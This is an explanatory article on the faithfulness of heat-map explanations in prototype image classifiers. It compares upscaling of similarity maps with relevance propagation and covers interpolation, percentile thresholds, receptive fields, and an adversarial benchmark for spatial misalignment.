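# Upscaled similarity maps and relevance propagation: how well heat maps show what an image network uses

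## Feature maps, prototypes and the pictures made from them

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to a class, such as a species of bird. To show which parts of the photograph mattered, researchers often draw a heat map, a coloured overlay that gives every pixel an importance value. Two methods of making heat maps start from the same small grid of numbers inside the network. Upscaling enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, while relevance propagation traces a score back through the network's layers to the pixels. Researchers have compared the two most directly on prototype networks, which classify a picture by matching its parts against stored parts of training pictures.

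### From a photograph to a coarse grid

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A part of the network called the backbone processes these numbers. In a convolutional backbone, such as a ResNet or a VGG network, each layer computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the layer before it, and some layers also halve the height and width of the grid. Five halvings reduce each side from 224 to 7. The output is the feature map, a 7 × 7 grid whose 49 positions each hold a vector of numbers (2,048 in a ResNet-50).

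Reading each position in the feature map as a description of one 32 × 32 square of the photograph (224 / 7 = 32) relies on an assumption, usually called spatial correspondence, that the backbone does not enforce.

A unit is anything in the network that yields one number per grid position, such as one entry of the feature vectors or a stored prototype that the network compares with every position. The unit's 49 values, arranged on the grid, form its activation map.

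A 7 × 7 table of numbers is hard to interpret, but drawing it over the photograph might show that the unit responds to a beak, or to something that should have no bearing on the class. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known case in which a network recognised horses by the photographer's watermark, while the horse contributed nothing to the score. Such a network is likely to fail once the watermark is gone. A good heat map would expose this problem, but accuracy figures would not, because the network can still do well on test pictures from the same collection.

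### ProtoPNet, from image to class

Most later prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tested it in *This Looks Like That* on two collections that have since become standard. CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with a mask that outlines the bird. Stanford Cars contains 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, without masks.

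ProtoPNet classifies a bird in five steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 feature map. Two extra layers then shorten each vector to 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
2. The network holds 10 prototypes per class, so 2,000 for the birds. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the feature map. For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 vectors: subtract entry by entry, square the differences, add them up.
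3. A formula converts each distance into a similarity. The 49 similarities for one prototype form its similarity map.
4. The network keeps the largest value in each map. This is the prototype's similarity score.
5. For each class, a final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by that class's weights and adds up the results. The class with the highest total wins.

The formula in the third step is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

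where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and so puts a ceiling on the score. With ε = 0.0001 and the natural logarithm, a perfect match (d² = 0) scores about 9.21. At d² = 0.1 the score has already dropped to 2.40, and at d² = 1 it is 0.69. Most of the range therefore belongs to near-perfect matches. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a head prototype and 4.392 against a wing prototype. Running the formula backwards with the same ε gives squared distances of roughly 0.0014 and 0.012, so a gap of about a hundredth in squared distance is worth two points.

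The weights in the last step start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. While those weights stay fixed, training shapes the backbone and the prototypes together. One penalty pulls some patch of each training picture towards a prototype of its own class, and another keeps the picture's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because "this is not a sparrow, so it may be a wren" makes a poor explanation. (In their survey of 53 papers, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, describe the final weights as constrained to be positive, which is stricter than what Chen and colleagues did.)

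On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone was modestly less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes (79.2% against 82.3%).

Step 4 matters most for heat maps because taking the maximum discards the location. The network keeps only the value 6.499 from this map and makes no further use of its position on the grid or of the other 48 values.

### How a prototype gets a photograph of its own

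During the first stage of training, a prototype is a vector that doesn't correspond to any picture. Chen and colleagues fix this with a step called projection, which searches all grid positions in all training images of the prototype's class, finds the vector closest to the prototype, and replaces the prototype with it. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, so each prototype has about 1,500 candidate vectors, not counting augmented copies.

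After projection, every prototype corresponds to exactly one position on the 7 × 7 grid of one training image, but it does not yet have an outline in pixels.

Overwriting 2,000 vectors might change the classifier's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin. The guarantee is fairly weak, because with ten prototypes per class it requires a lead of roughly 14 to 16 points, and the proof assumes that the weights to other classes are exactly zero. Measurements on a related network, ProtoTree, are more reassuring. Its average accuracy on the birds was 82.192% before the replacement and 82.199% after it.

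### ProtoTree

ProtoTree keeps the backbone, the prototypes and the comparison at every grid position, but replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) places one prototype at each branching point. The network finds the prototype's best match anywhere on the grid and uses its similarity as the probability of taking the right branch, which means "this part is present". The left branch gets the remaining probability.

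Each leaf of the tree stores a distribution over the classes, and its weight is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Suppose the path to a leaf turns right at two prototypes with similarities 0.9 and 0.8, then left at a prototype with similarity 0.1. The left turn has probability 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the leaf's weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The prediction is the weighted average of all the leaves' distributions.

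For this to work, similarity has to lie between 0 and 1. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) writes the formula in its usual form, exp(−d²). Nauta and colleagues' own paper uses the unsquared distance, exp(−d). Both formulas give 1 for a perfect match and about 0.37 at a distance of 1. Between those distances they differ noticeably. At d² = 0.1, exp(−d²) gives 0.90 and exp(−d) gives 0.73.

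After training, one can skip the averaging and follow only the most probable route through the tree. This gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of the bird test images. An explanation then consists of a sequence of about eight of the tree's roughly 200 prototypes. For a white-breasted nuthatch, Nauta and colleagues list the matches along the route as a dark tail, a contrasting eye, a sky background, a white chest and a blue-grey wing. They mark the sky as a bias the network has learned.

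ProtoTree's 82.2% accuracy on birds also beats ProtoPNet's 79.2%. I put little weight on that difference as evidence that the decision tree helps, because ProtoTree used a larger backbone pretrained on photographs of plants and animals.

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree belong to a larger family. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 related models. Eight of them measure similarity by distance in this way, and most of the others use the angle between the vectors or a probability distribution.

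### The score decides, and the picture comes afterwards

Explanation methods are broadly either post-hoc or built into the network's design. Post-hoc methods are attempts to work out what a finished network did, while a network that is interpretable by design has a decision procedure that a person can follow directly. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) give the usual argument for interpretable design, which is that post-hoc explanations have no tie to the network's inner workings and so can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues classify ProtoPNet as interpretable by design because its explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc".

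That is true of the similarity scores but not of the heat maps, which are made after the network has named the species. ProtoPNet's code makes a heat map by enlarging the 7 × 7 similarity map to 224 × 224 by interpolation. The same routine draws the picture of the prototype on its training image, so an explanation of the form "this looks like that" contains two such pictures, and either can be inaccurate.

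The routine that draws the explanations does not affect the network's classifications. If it were replaced with one that always highlights the top left corner, the explanations would be worthless, but the network would classify every bird exactly as before. Researchers do swap the routine in practice. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) treated visualisation as a separate component of the model. They evaluated ProtoPNet and two of its successors, and drew the prototypes with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the similarity score back to the pixels.

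Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can check the first two from the arithmetic, without a picture, but a person can judge the third only by looking at the prototypes' pictures. If a picture marks a branch while the score came from the bird sitting on it, the person will reject a sound prototype. The "sky background" on the nuthatch's route is an interpretation of this kind of picture.

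ProtoPNet's heat map has a better basis than many post-hoc explanations. It is made from a similarity map that the network computes as an intermediate result, and the maximum of that map is exactly where the best match occurred on the grid. The uncertainty enters when the map is upscaled from the grid to the pixels.

### Faithful, plausible, and what a method knows about the model

A wrong picture lacks faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They write about language systems, but the distinction applies directly to heat maps. A heat map of a similarity score is faithful to the extent that the pixels it marks are the ones that influence the score, and plausible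 if it neatly covers the bird's head.

An explanation can be convincing and useful without reflecting the model's reasoning at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also write that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise," so models built to be transparent should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

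They add that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on a given model and task. Measuring even that requires indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

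A method is usually called model-agnostic if it needs only a network's inputs and outputs, so that it works on any architecture. Upscaling also needs the similarity map from inside the network, but Gautam and colleagues still call it model-agnostic. The label makes sense in a narrower way, because upscaling does not depend on how the backbone computed the map. Two backbones with entirely different layers would get the same heat map if they produced the same 49 numbers in the similarity map.

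A model-specific method, which Gautam and colleagues call "model-aware", uses the layers and weights that led to the score. PRP is such a method, so it could return different heat maps for those two backbones. It has access to information that upscaling discards, but whether it uses that information well has to be tested.

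## Enlarging a small map to the size of the image

A ProtoPNet similarity map holds 49 values, while the photograph has 50,176 pixels. To draw a heat map, the software has to compute a value for every pixel from those 49. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the prototype's 7 × 7 similarity map.
2. Enlarge the map to 224 × 224 by interpolation, which computes each pixel's value as a weighted sum of nearby grid values.
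3. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map and keep the pixels at or above it.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that encloses those pixels, or colour the whole map and lay it over the photograph.

In their main text, Chen and colleagues call the second step "upsampling" without naming the interpolation. Xu-Darme and colleagues identify it as cubic, as do Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. Bilinear interpolation is simpler, and many other heat-map methods use it.

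### Bilinear interpolation

The software first has to place the pixels on the grid. It treats each grid value as sitting at the centre of a 32 × 32 square of the photograph. With rows, columns and pixels all counted from 0, pixel i then has the grid coordinate

u = (i + 0.5) / 32 − 0.5.

The pixel in column 100 and row 60 gets the coordinates 2.64 and 1.39, so it lies between grid columns 2 and 3 and between grid rows 1 and 2. Write a = 0.64 and b = 0.39 for the fractional parts. The pixel's value is

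(1 − a)(1 − b) · top left + a(1 − b) · top right + (1 − a)b · bottom left + ab · bottom right.

Suppose the four surrounding cells hold 6 and 2 in the upper row and 1 and 0 in the lower row. The pixel gets 0.22 × 6 + 0.39 × 2 + 0.14 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or about 2.24. It lies inside the square of the top right cell, whose value is 2, but the 6 in the neighbouring cell raises its value above 2.

The four weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so a bilinear map can't go above the highest grid value or below the lowest. But it does spread values across cell borders. If a single cell in the middle of the grid has a high value and all others are zero, only 56% of the enlarged map's total lies inside that cell's own square (three quarters in each direction, and 0.75² = 0.5625). The other 44% falls in neighbouring cells. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) call this boundary bleeding in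 *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate*.

All the smooth shading inside a square comes from this formula. The network computed one number for the square, and the software used that number and its neighbours to calculate 1,024 numbers. Carmichael and colleagues warn that the added resolution leads non-experts to believe that someone has estimated the importance of each pixel.

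### Bicubic interpolation and overshoot

Bicubic interpolation uses the nearest 16 cells instead of four, and some of its weights are negative. In one common version, a pixel halfway between two cells in a row gives those two a weight of 19/32 each and the next cell on either side a weight of −3/32. The weights still add up to 1, but the result can leave the range of the original values. Here is what happens to a row of cells with the values 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0:

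| Position | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the first two cells (0 and 0) | 0 | −0.47 |
| Halfway between the second and third (0 and 5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Halfway between the third and fourth (5 and 5) | 5 | 5.94 |

The bicubic row peaks at 5.94, on the border between the two matching cells, although no match scored above 5. The row also dips below zero, which ProtoPNet's similarity formula can never produce because its logarithm is always positive. Buono and colleagues call these ripples "ringing" and count them among the ways enlargement creates false areas of high importance.

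I expect the overshoot to matter less for ProtoPNet than the threshold does. In this example, the overshoot moves the peak by at most half a cell, or 16 pixels, while the threshold determines how much of the photograph is marked.

### The top 5% of every picture

One cell's 1,024 pixels make up about 2% of the photograph. The top 5% is about 2,509 pixels, or roughly two and a half cells. Apart from ties, that number depends only on the size of the photograph, so a prototype that responds to an eye gets the same number of pixels as one that responds to a whole wing.

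The rectangle is even larger. When a single matching cell on an otherwise empty map is enlarged bilinearly, the pixels above the threshold extend about 28 pixels from the cell's centre in each direction. The rectangle around them is 56 pixels wide and covers three times the area of the cell. Some of the "top 5%" pixels have only 13% of the peak value.

A percentile threshold also marks a region when the prototype is absent. In a photograph with nothing like the prototype, 48 cells might have a similarity of 0.30 and one a similarity of 0.31. By ProtoPNet's formula, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 2.86 and 2.75 from the prototype, whereas the woodpecker's head was about 0.0014 from its prototype. If that one cell rose from 0.31 to 6.5, the order of the pixels in the enlarged map wouldn't change, so the rectangle would stay where it was. If the software also stretched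 each map to the range from 0 to 1 before colouring it, the two overlays would look identical too.

A viewer can tell the two cases apart only by the similarity score. Chen and colleagues print the score in their explanations, which helps a reader who knows that 6.5 is high and 0.3 is low. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both show a pair of pictures only if the score passes a set threshold. This is a sensible safeguard, but it acts on the score. The percentile step would still draw a rectangle for any map it was given.

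Carmichael and colleagues point out that the rectangle can also mark wildly inaccurate parts of the photograph when several cells have similar values. For example, two cells might match equally well, one near the top left corner (row 1, column 1) and the other near the bottom right (row 5, column 5), with no match between them. The top 5% then splits into two regions, and the smallest rectangle around both is about 171 pixels wide. It covers 58% of the photograph, including the empty middle. A coloured overlay would show the two regions correctly.

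Xu-Darme and colleagues kept only the top 2% of pixels when they drew their own pictures with other methods. In a 224 × 224 photograph, that is about 1,004 pixels, almost the area of one cell. Pictures of the same prototype that show the top 2% and the top 5% of pixels can therefore look quite different even if the underlying maps agree.

### Enlarging the whole map or only the best cell

ProtoPNet enlarges the whole similarity map. According to Nauta and colleagues, ProtoTree enlarges the similarity map with bicubic interpolation, then shows a rectangular patch at the location of the best match. Xu-Darme and colleagues report that ProtoTree sets every cell except the best one to zero before enlarging the map.

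Zeroing the other cells matches how the network computes the score, because it uses only the maximum. It also removes the case of the two distant islands. But it leaves very little information in the picture. With one nonzero cell on a 7 × 7 grid, there are only 49 possible heat maps, apart from their brightness, and the blob's shape contains no information about the bird. A viewer also can't see whether the second-highest value was much lower than the maximum or almost equal to it.

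In some networks, the score does depend on the whole map. Schlinge and colleagues give the formula for ProtoPool, a successor of ProtoPNet that shares prototypes between classes. Its similarity score is the maximum of the map minus the average of the map, so raising the value of a cell other than the best one by 1 lowers the score by 1/49. A second bright area therefore slightly lowers a ProtoPool score but has no effect on a ProtoPNet score, although the colours look the same in both heat maps.

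According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, ProtoPool, ProtoPShare, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet reuse ProtoPNet's code, including the enlargement step. Carmichael and colleagues say that most papers on ProtoPNet's successors don't discuss this step.

### The same step in other methods

Researchers enlarged activation maps before prototype networks existed, and the methods differ mainly in what they enlarge.

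Network Dissection (2017) enlarges the activation map of a single unit and measures how much the marked region overlaps with regions that people have labelled as, say, "lamp" or "grass". It sets one threshold per unit so that only the top 0.5% of that unit's values over an entire collection of images pass. This avoids the problem of the absent prototype, because an image to which the unit barely responds gets no marked region. *Upsampling Map*, a documentation page for the Python library DNNBrain, describes a simpler approach in which users first check that their images strongly activate the unit, then enlarge and threshold its map.

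Class activation mapping (2016) enlarges a map for a whole class. It applies to networks that average each entry of the feature vectors over the grid and then multiply the averages by the class's weights. Multiplying before averaging gives one number per grid position, and these form a 7 × 7 map whose average is the class score (ignoring any constant term). Each cell is therefore a contribution to the score, unlike the cells in a ProtoPNet similarity map.

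Grad-CAM (2017) extends the idea to networks without that averaging layer. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) describe the method in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*. Grad-CAM takes the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last, and multiplies them by a function of the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to small changes in those activations. It then averages over the entries of the feature vectors, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and enlarges it. The three variants that Wilfling and colleagues tested alongside it differ only in the function of the gradient.

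According to Buono and colleagues, class activation mapping and related methods typically start from maps of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 and enlarge them by bilinear interpolation. Each cell of a 14 × 14 map covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, or about 0.5% of its area.

### Where sharper edges come from

Interpolated heat maps look blurred next to the crisp outline of a bird in the photograph, so several groups have tried to sharpen them. How faithful a sharpened map is depends on whether the added detail comes from the network or from the photograph.

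Buono and colleagues show why interpolation alone can't supply the detail missing from a coarse map. They trained a model on synthetic shapes so that they knew which region mattered, then made heat maps for a square, a triangle and a circle. The important regions had different shapes, but the enlarged maps all showed the same pattern. If two pictures produce the same coarse map, no interpolation formula can recover the difference between them.

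One alternative keeps each cell's total fixed and redistributes it among the cell's pixels. The photograph is first divided into segments, and each segment gets a score between 0 and 1 for how much it matters to the prediction. A pixel in a segment with score s then receives a share of the cell's total proportional to exp(s/ε), so a smaller ε gives high-scoring segments a larger share. Suppose a cell is half wing and half sky, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and ε = 0.25. Each wing pixel gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as each sky pixel, so the wing receives 88% of the cell's total and the sky 12%.

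Buono and colleagues prove that bilinear and bicubic interpolation violate three requirements that their method satisfies: each cell's total should stay within the cell, pixels in more important segments should get more, and nothing outside a cell should affect the values inside it. How much these proofs matter depends on whether the requirements are appropriate. The first makes good sense for class activation mapping, where the cells add up to the class score, but less for ProtoPNet, whose score is the maximum of the map rather than a sum of its cells. Interpolation could hardly meet the second, since it receives no segment scores as input.

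In tests by its developers on models with known important regions, the new method reduced infidelity, an error measure for heat maps, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The developers also report improvements on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CUB-200. But the segmentation determines where an edge falls inside a cell, and all pixels of the same segment within that cell get the same value. The segment scores can reflect the network's evidence, but they can't show which part of a segment the network used.

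Guided upscaling uses the photograph more directly. In joint bilateral upsampling, a technique from 2007, a cell's weight for a given pixel depends on how close the cell is to the pixel and how well their colours match. If a cell over a black wing has value 6 and a neighbouring cell over pale sky has value 0, bilinear interpolation gives about 3 to the pixels halfway between them. If colour matching instead gives a weight of 0.9 to the cell with the matching colour and 0.1 to the other, a black pixel there gets 5.4 and a pale pixel next to it gets 0.6, so the heat map has a sharp edge along the wing.

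That edge comes from the photograph. If the outline of the wing were ten pixels further left and the grid values stayed the same, the edge would move left by the same amount. If the network had responded to a strip of sky beside the wing, inside the same cell, the guided map would still put most of the importance on the wing, making it more plausible than a blurred map but less faithful.

Learned upscalers, developed since 2024, replace the fixed colour rule with a trained one and enlarge the feature vectors themselves. One way to train them is to require the enlarged features, when shrunk again, to match the backbone's coarse features for several slightly shifted or zoomed copies of the photograph. These copies do add evidence from the network. For example, shifting the photograph by 8 pixels moves it a quarter of a cell relative to the grid, and the backbone then computes 49 new vectors.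 Buono and colleagues mention Augmented Grad-CAM and Jitter-CAM, which also use transformed copies to get finer detail than the coarse grid provides.

How an upscaler runs determines whether the fine detail in its heat map reflects what the network computed, although the finished maps look much the same. If the upscaler combines many runs of the backbone on the same photograph, some of the detail does. If it makes a single pass over a new photograph, it has only one coarse map from the backbone, so any new detail inside a cell must come from the photograph and from patterns learned in training.

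In a prototype network, enlarging the features before comparing them with a prototype can give a different result from enlarging the similarity map. Suppose the prototype is the number 0 and two neighbouring cells hold −0.5 and 0.5. Each has a squared distance of 0.25 and a similarity of about 1.61. Halfway between them, interpolating the similarities gives 1.61, but interpolating the features gives 0, a perfect match with a similarity of 9.21. A learned upscaler would not just average its inputs, but the heat map could still show a strong match that was absent from the classifier's own similarity map.

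### Cost and ease of use

Plain upscaling takes very little computation. A bicubic enlargement needs 16 multiplications per pixel, or about 800,000 for the whole photograph, while a ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion to process the photograph. A ProtoPNet has already computed its similarity maps by then, so it can draw heat maps for all 2,000 prototypes with less computation than a second run of the network.

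Relevance propagation needs a separate backward pass through the backbone for each prototype's score. When Xu-Darme and colleagues timed PRP on a laptop graphics card, one pass took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph (ten in this test). The time hardly matters for a handful of prototypes, but it adds up for someone inspecting every prototype on thousands of photographs.

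Upscaling also needs no special rules for different layer types in the backbone, so the same few lines of code work for a VGG network and a ResNet. The remaining choices, interpolation and threshold, are easy to state and vary. A researcher who suspects that a pattern comes from the interpolation can display the 49 values as plain squares.

The whole-map version also shows every place where the prototype matched. If a wing prototype responds to both wings of a bird in flight, or to a wing and a similarly striped branch, the overlay shows both matches and their relative strengths. PRP starts only from the highest value, so it leaves out the second match unless someone runs it again from that match's grid position.

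## When a grid position does not match the same place in the image

Upscaling draws each value of the similarity map over one square of the photograph, but the value usually depends on a much larger area.

### Working back from the grid to the pixels

The receptive field of a grid position is the set of all pixels that can change its value. A small backbone might have three layers, each computing weighted sums over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods and moving two steps at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the grid in each direction. After three layers, neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, and upscaling would draw each one as an 8 × 8 square.

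It is enough to follow one row, counting from 0. Upscaling would draw output position 2 over pixels 16 to 23. The backbone computes it as follows:

1. The third layer combines positions 3 to 5 of the second layer's output.
2. The second layer computed those three values from positions 5 to 11 of the first layer's output.
3. The first layer computed those seven values from pixels 9 to 23.

The value therefore depends on 15 pixels in each direction, or 225 pixels in total, while the square drawn for it has 64.

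A layer with a window of width k widens the receptive field by (k − 1) × j, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in that layer's input. j starts at 1 and is multiplied by each layer's stride. For the three layers in the example, the receptive field is 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 15 pixels wide. Without the strides, it would be only 7 × 7 pixels. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) uses this case without strides as its example.

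The example has a second problem, which is that pixels 9 to 23 are centred on pixel 16, the left edge of the drawn square. This happens because the backbone adds one row or column of zeros at each border of its input, as most networks with 3 × 3 windows do. In the usual PyTorch version of ResNet, the same effect puts the centre of each receptive field at the top left corner of its 32 × 32 square, so upscaling draws every value about 16 pixels too far right and too far down. VGG networks, which shrink their grids with 2 × 2 windows, don't have this shift.

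For full-size backbones, the rule gives receptive fields 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, 268 in VGG-19 and 899 in ResNet-34, while the photograph is only 224 pixels wide. Carmichael and colleagues summarise a backbone by its mean receptive field, the share of the photograph that a grid position depends on, averaged over all positions. In VGG-19, a corner position depends on about 45% of the photograph, since most of its field lies beyond the edge. The central position depends on all of it, and the average is about 70%. This average is the lowest among the backbones that earlier papers on prototype networks had tested. Most of the others have a mean receptive field of 100%, so every value in their similarity maps depends on every pixel. Carmichael and colleagues therefore ask whether it is fair to mark 5% of the photograph as the part that produced the score.

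### Why the marked region often looks right

A pixel that can influence a value may influence it very little. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out how this influence spreads over the receptive field. They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel.

The simplest case is a stack of layers with stride 1, windows of width 3 and all weights equal to 1. The influence of a pixel is then the number of paths from it to the output. In one row, the counts are

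- 1, 1, 1 after one layer,
- 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two,
- 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three.

The central pixel has seven paths and the outermost pixels have one each. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre of the 7 × 7 field has 49 times the influence of a corner. As the number of layers grows, the counts approach a bell curve (a Gaussian). Luo and colleagues show that its standard deviation after n layers is

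√(n(k² − 1) / 12).

The theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n, but the bell curve widens only with √n. With 20 layers and k = 3, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide and the curve has a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along a row comes from a stretch of 15 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels wide and the stretch is 29 pixels. The stretch's share of the field falls from 36% to 18%. Luo and colleagues call the area with noticeable influence the effective receptive field.

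*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives the same square-root growth by treating each layer as a step of diffusion, in which a pixel's intensity spreads evenly over its neighbours.

Real networks don't have equal weights. Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights, where the variance of the gradient has the bell shape, and to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, under some simplifying assumptions. In their simulations, the effective field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. They also find that strides enlarge the effective field and that skip connections (the shortcuts around layers in a ResNet) shrink it. The field also grows during training, so the formula is a better guide to untrained networks than to trained ones.

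It still gives a rough idea of scale. Each layer's variance is multiplied by j², and the results are added. If we treat max-pooling as averaging, the standard deviation for VGG-16 is about 28 pixels, so most of the influence comes from a stretch about 110 pixels wide, about half the theoretical 212. For ResNet-34 without its skip connections, the standard deviation is about 77 pixels, and even the effective field would be wider than the photograph. The skip connections reduce this width, but I would not assume they reduce it to 32 pixels, the width of one square.

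In an ordinary convolutional network, the heat map's bright region is far smaller than the area that has influence, but its middle is a sensible guess at where the influence peaks. This explains much of why upscaled maps look right. Another reason is that researchers often crop the bird pictures to the bird, so a box in almost any central position will land on part of it.

The effective receptive field is also an average. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* obtains a clean map of it by adding up the positive gradients over a large amount of data. In a single photograph, a branch far from the grid position could matter much more than pixels at that distance do on average.

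### Transposing the feature map

Carmichael and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the receptive field. Suppose we add a final step to the backbone that transposes the feature map, swapping its rows and columns. A vector at row 1, column 5 moves to row 5, column 1. ProtoPNet keeps each prototype's best match wherever it occurs, so the similarity scores and the predicted species stay the same. But the highlighted area in the upscaled heat map moves from the upper right of the photograph to the lower left.

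The network used exactly the same pixels in both cases, so at least one of the two heat maps must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the similarity map or the score. The same argument applies to any other rearrangement of the 49 vectors. An upscaled map can be right only if each grid position happens to match the same place in the image.

Nobody builds a backbone that transposes its output, and an ordinary convolutional network could hardly learn to do so, because it applies the same weights everywhere. If the bird moves 32 pixels to the right, its features move one cell to the right, apart from effects at the borders. In a transposed map, they would move one cell down. But the network could learn a constant displacement. If each cell stored the features of what lies two cells to its left, for example, the heat map would be off by 64 pixels in every photograph. ProtoPNet's training does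 not directly penalize such a displacement.

The argument proves that upscaling needs spatial correspondence, but not that the networks people use lack it. That takes an experiment.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) designed a benchmark to measure this mismatch. If the marked box contains what the prototype responded to, changes to the rest of the photograph should not affect the similarity map. They define the spatial misalignment of an explanation as the largest change in the similarity map that altering only pixels outside the box can cause.

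Finding the true maximum would mean trying every possible alteration, so the test uses an adversarial attack, a search for small changes that do the most damage:

1. For each test photograph of a bird, find the prototype with the highest similarity score.
2. Enlarge its similarity map bilinearly and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of pixels.
3. Compute how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel outside the rectangle, and change those pixels in the direction that lowers it.
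4. Repeat this for 40 steps, with a limit of 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total.
5. Run the altered photograph through the network and compare the results.

Sacha and colleagues use three measures of what happened to the prototype. Location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new rectangles, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If a square shifts sideways by 14% of its width, the location change is about 25%. Activation change is the drop in the similarity score as a share of its original value. Rank change is how many more prototypes of other classes score higher than the attacked one after the attack. They also record the network's accuracy before and after the attack.

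They tested four prototype networks with a ResNet-34 backbone and averaged three training runs of each:

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

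In ProtoPNet, the best-matching prototype's score fell by almost a quarter even though no pixel in its box had changed. A score of 6.5 would drop to about 5.0.

Some networks do better in the activation column because of their similarity formulas. In ProtoPNet's formula, a rise in squared distance from about 0.0014 to only 0.007 is enough to cause the drop from 6.5 to 5.0. TesNet projects the feature vector onto the prototype, so the same small movement would barely change its score. Sacha and colleagues suspect that the similarity function explains TesNet's good result, because removing the network's two special training penalties did not worsen its activation change.

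To compare networks, I would trust the rank and accuracy columns more than the activation column. ProtoTree's activation change is only 6.5%, but its rank change is almost as large as ProtoPNet's, and it lost 12 points of accuracy, more than any other network in the table.

Replacing the ResNet-34 backbone with VGG-16 also reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 7.0% and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.2. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's narrower receptive field, which is 212 pixels wide, compared with 899 for ResNet-34. But the two backbones differ in other ways, and the VGG version was less accurate to begin with (71.0%).

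### From a worst case to an ordinary photograph

The attack shows that pixels outside the box can change the score, so the large receptive fields matter in practice, but it doesn't measure how much those pixels contributed to the score in the original photograph.

Changes chosen by an attacker can affect a score far more than random changes of the same size. Suppose the score depends linearly on 100,000 colour values outside the box, each with the same tiny influence. An attacker who knows the direction of every influence can change all the values so that their effects add up. If the changes have random directions instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of √100,000, or about 316. The outer part of a receptive field may consist of many such faint influences, so a network could respond almost entirely to the bird's head in normal use and still do badly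 in this test.

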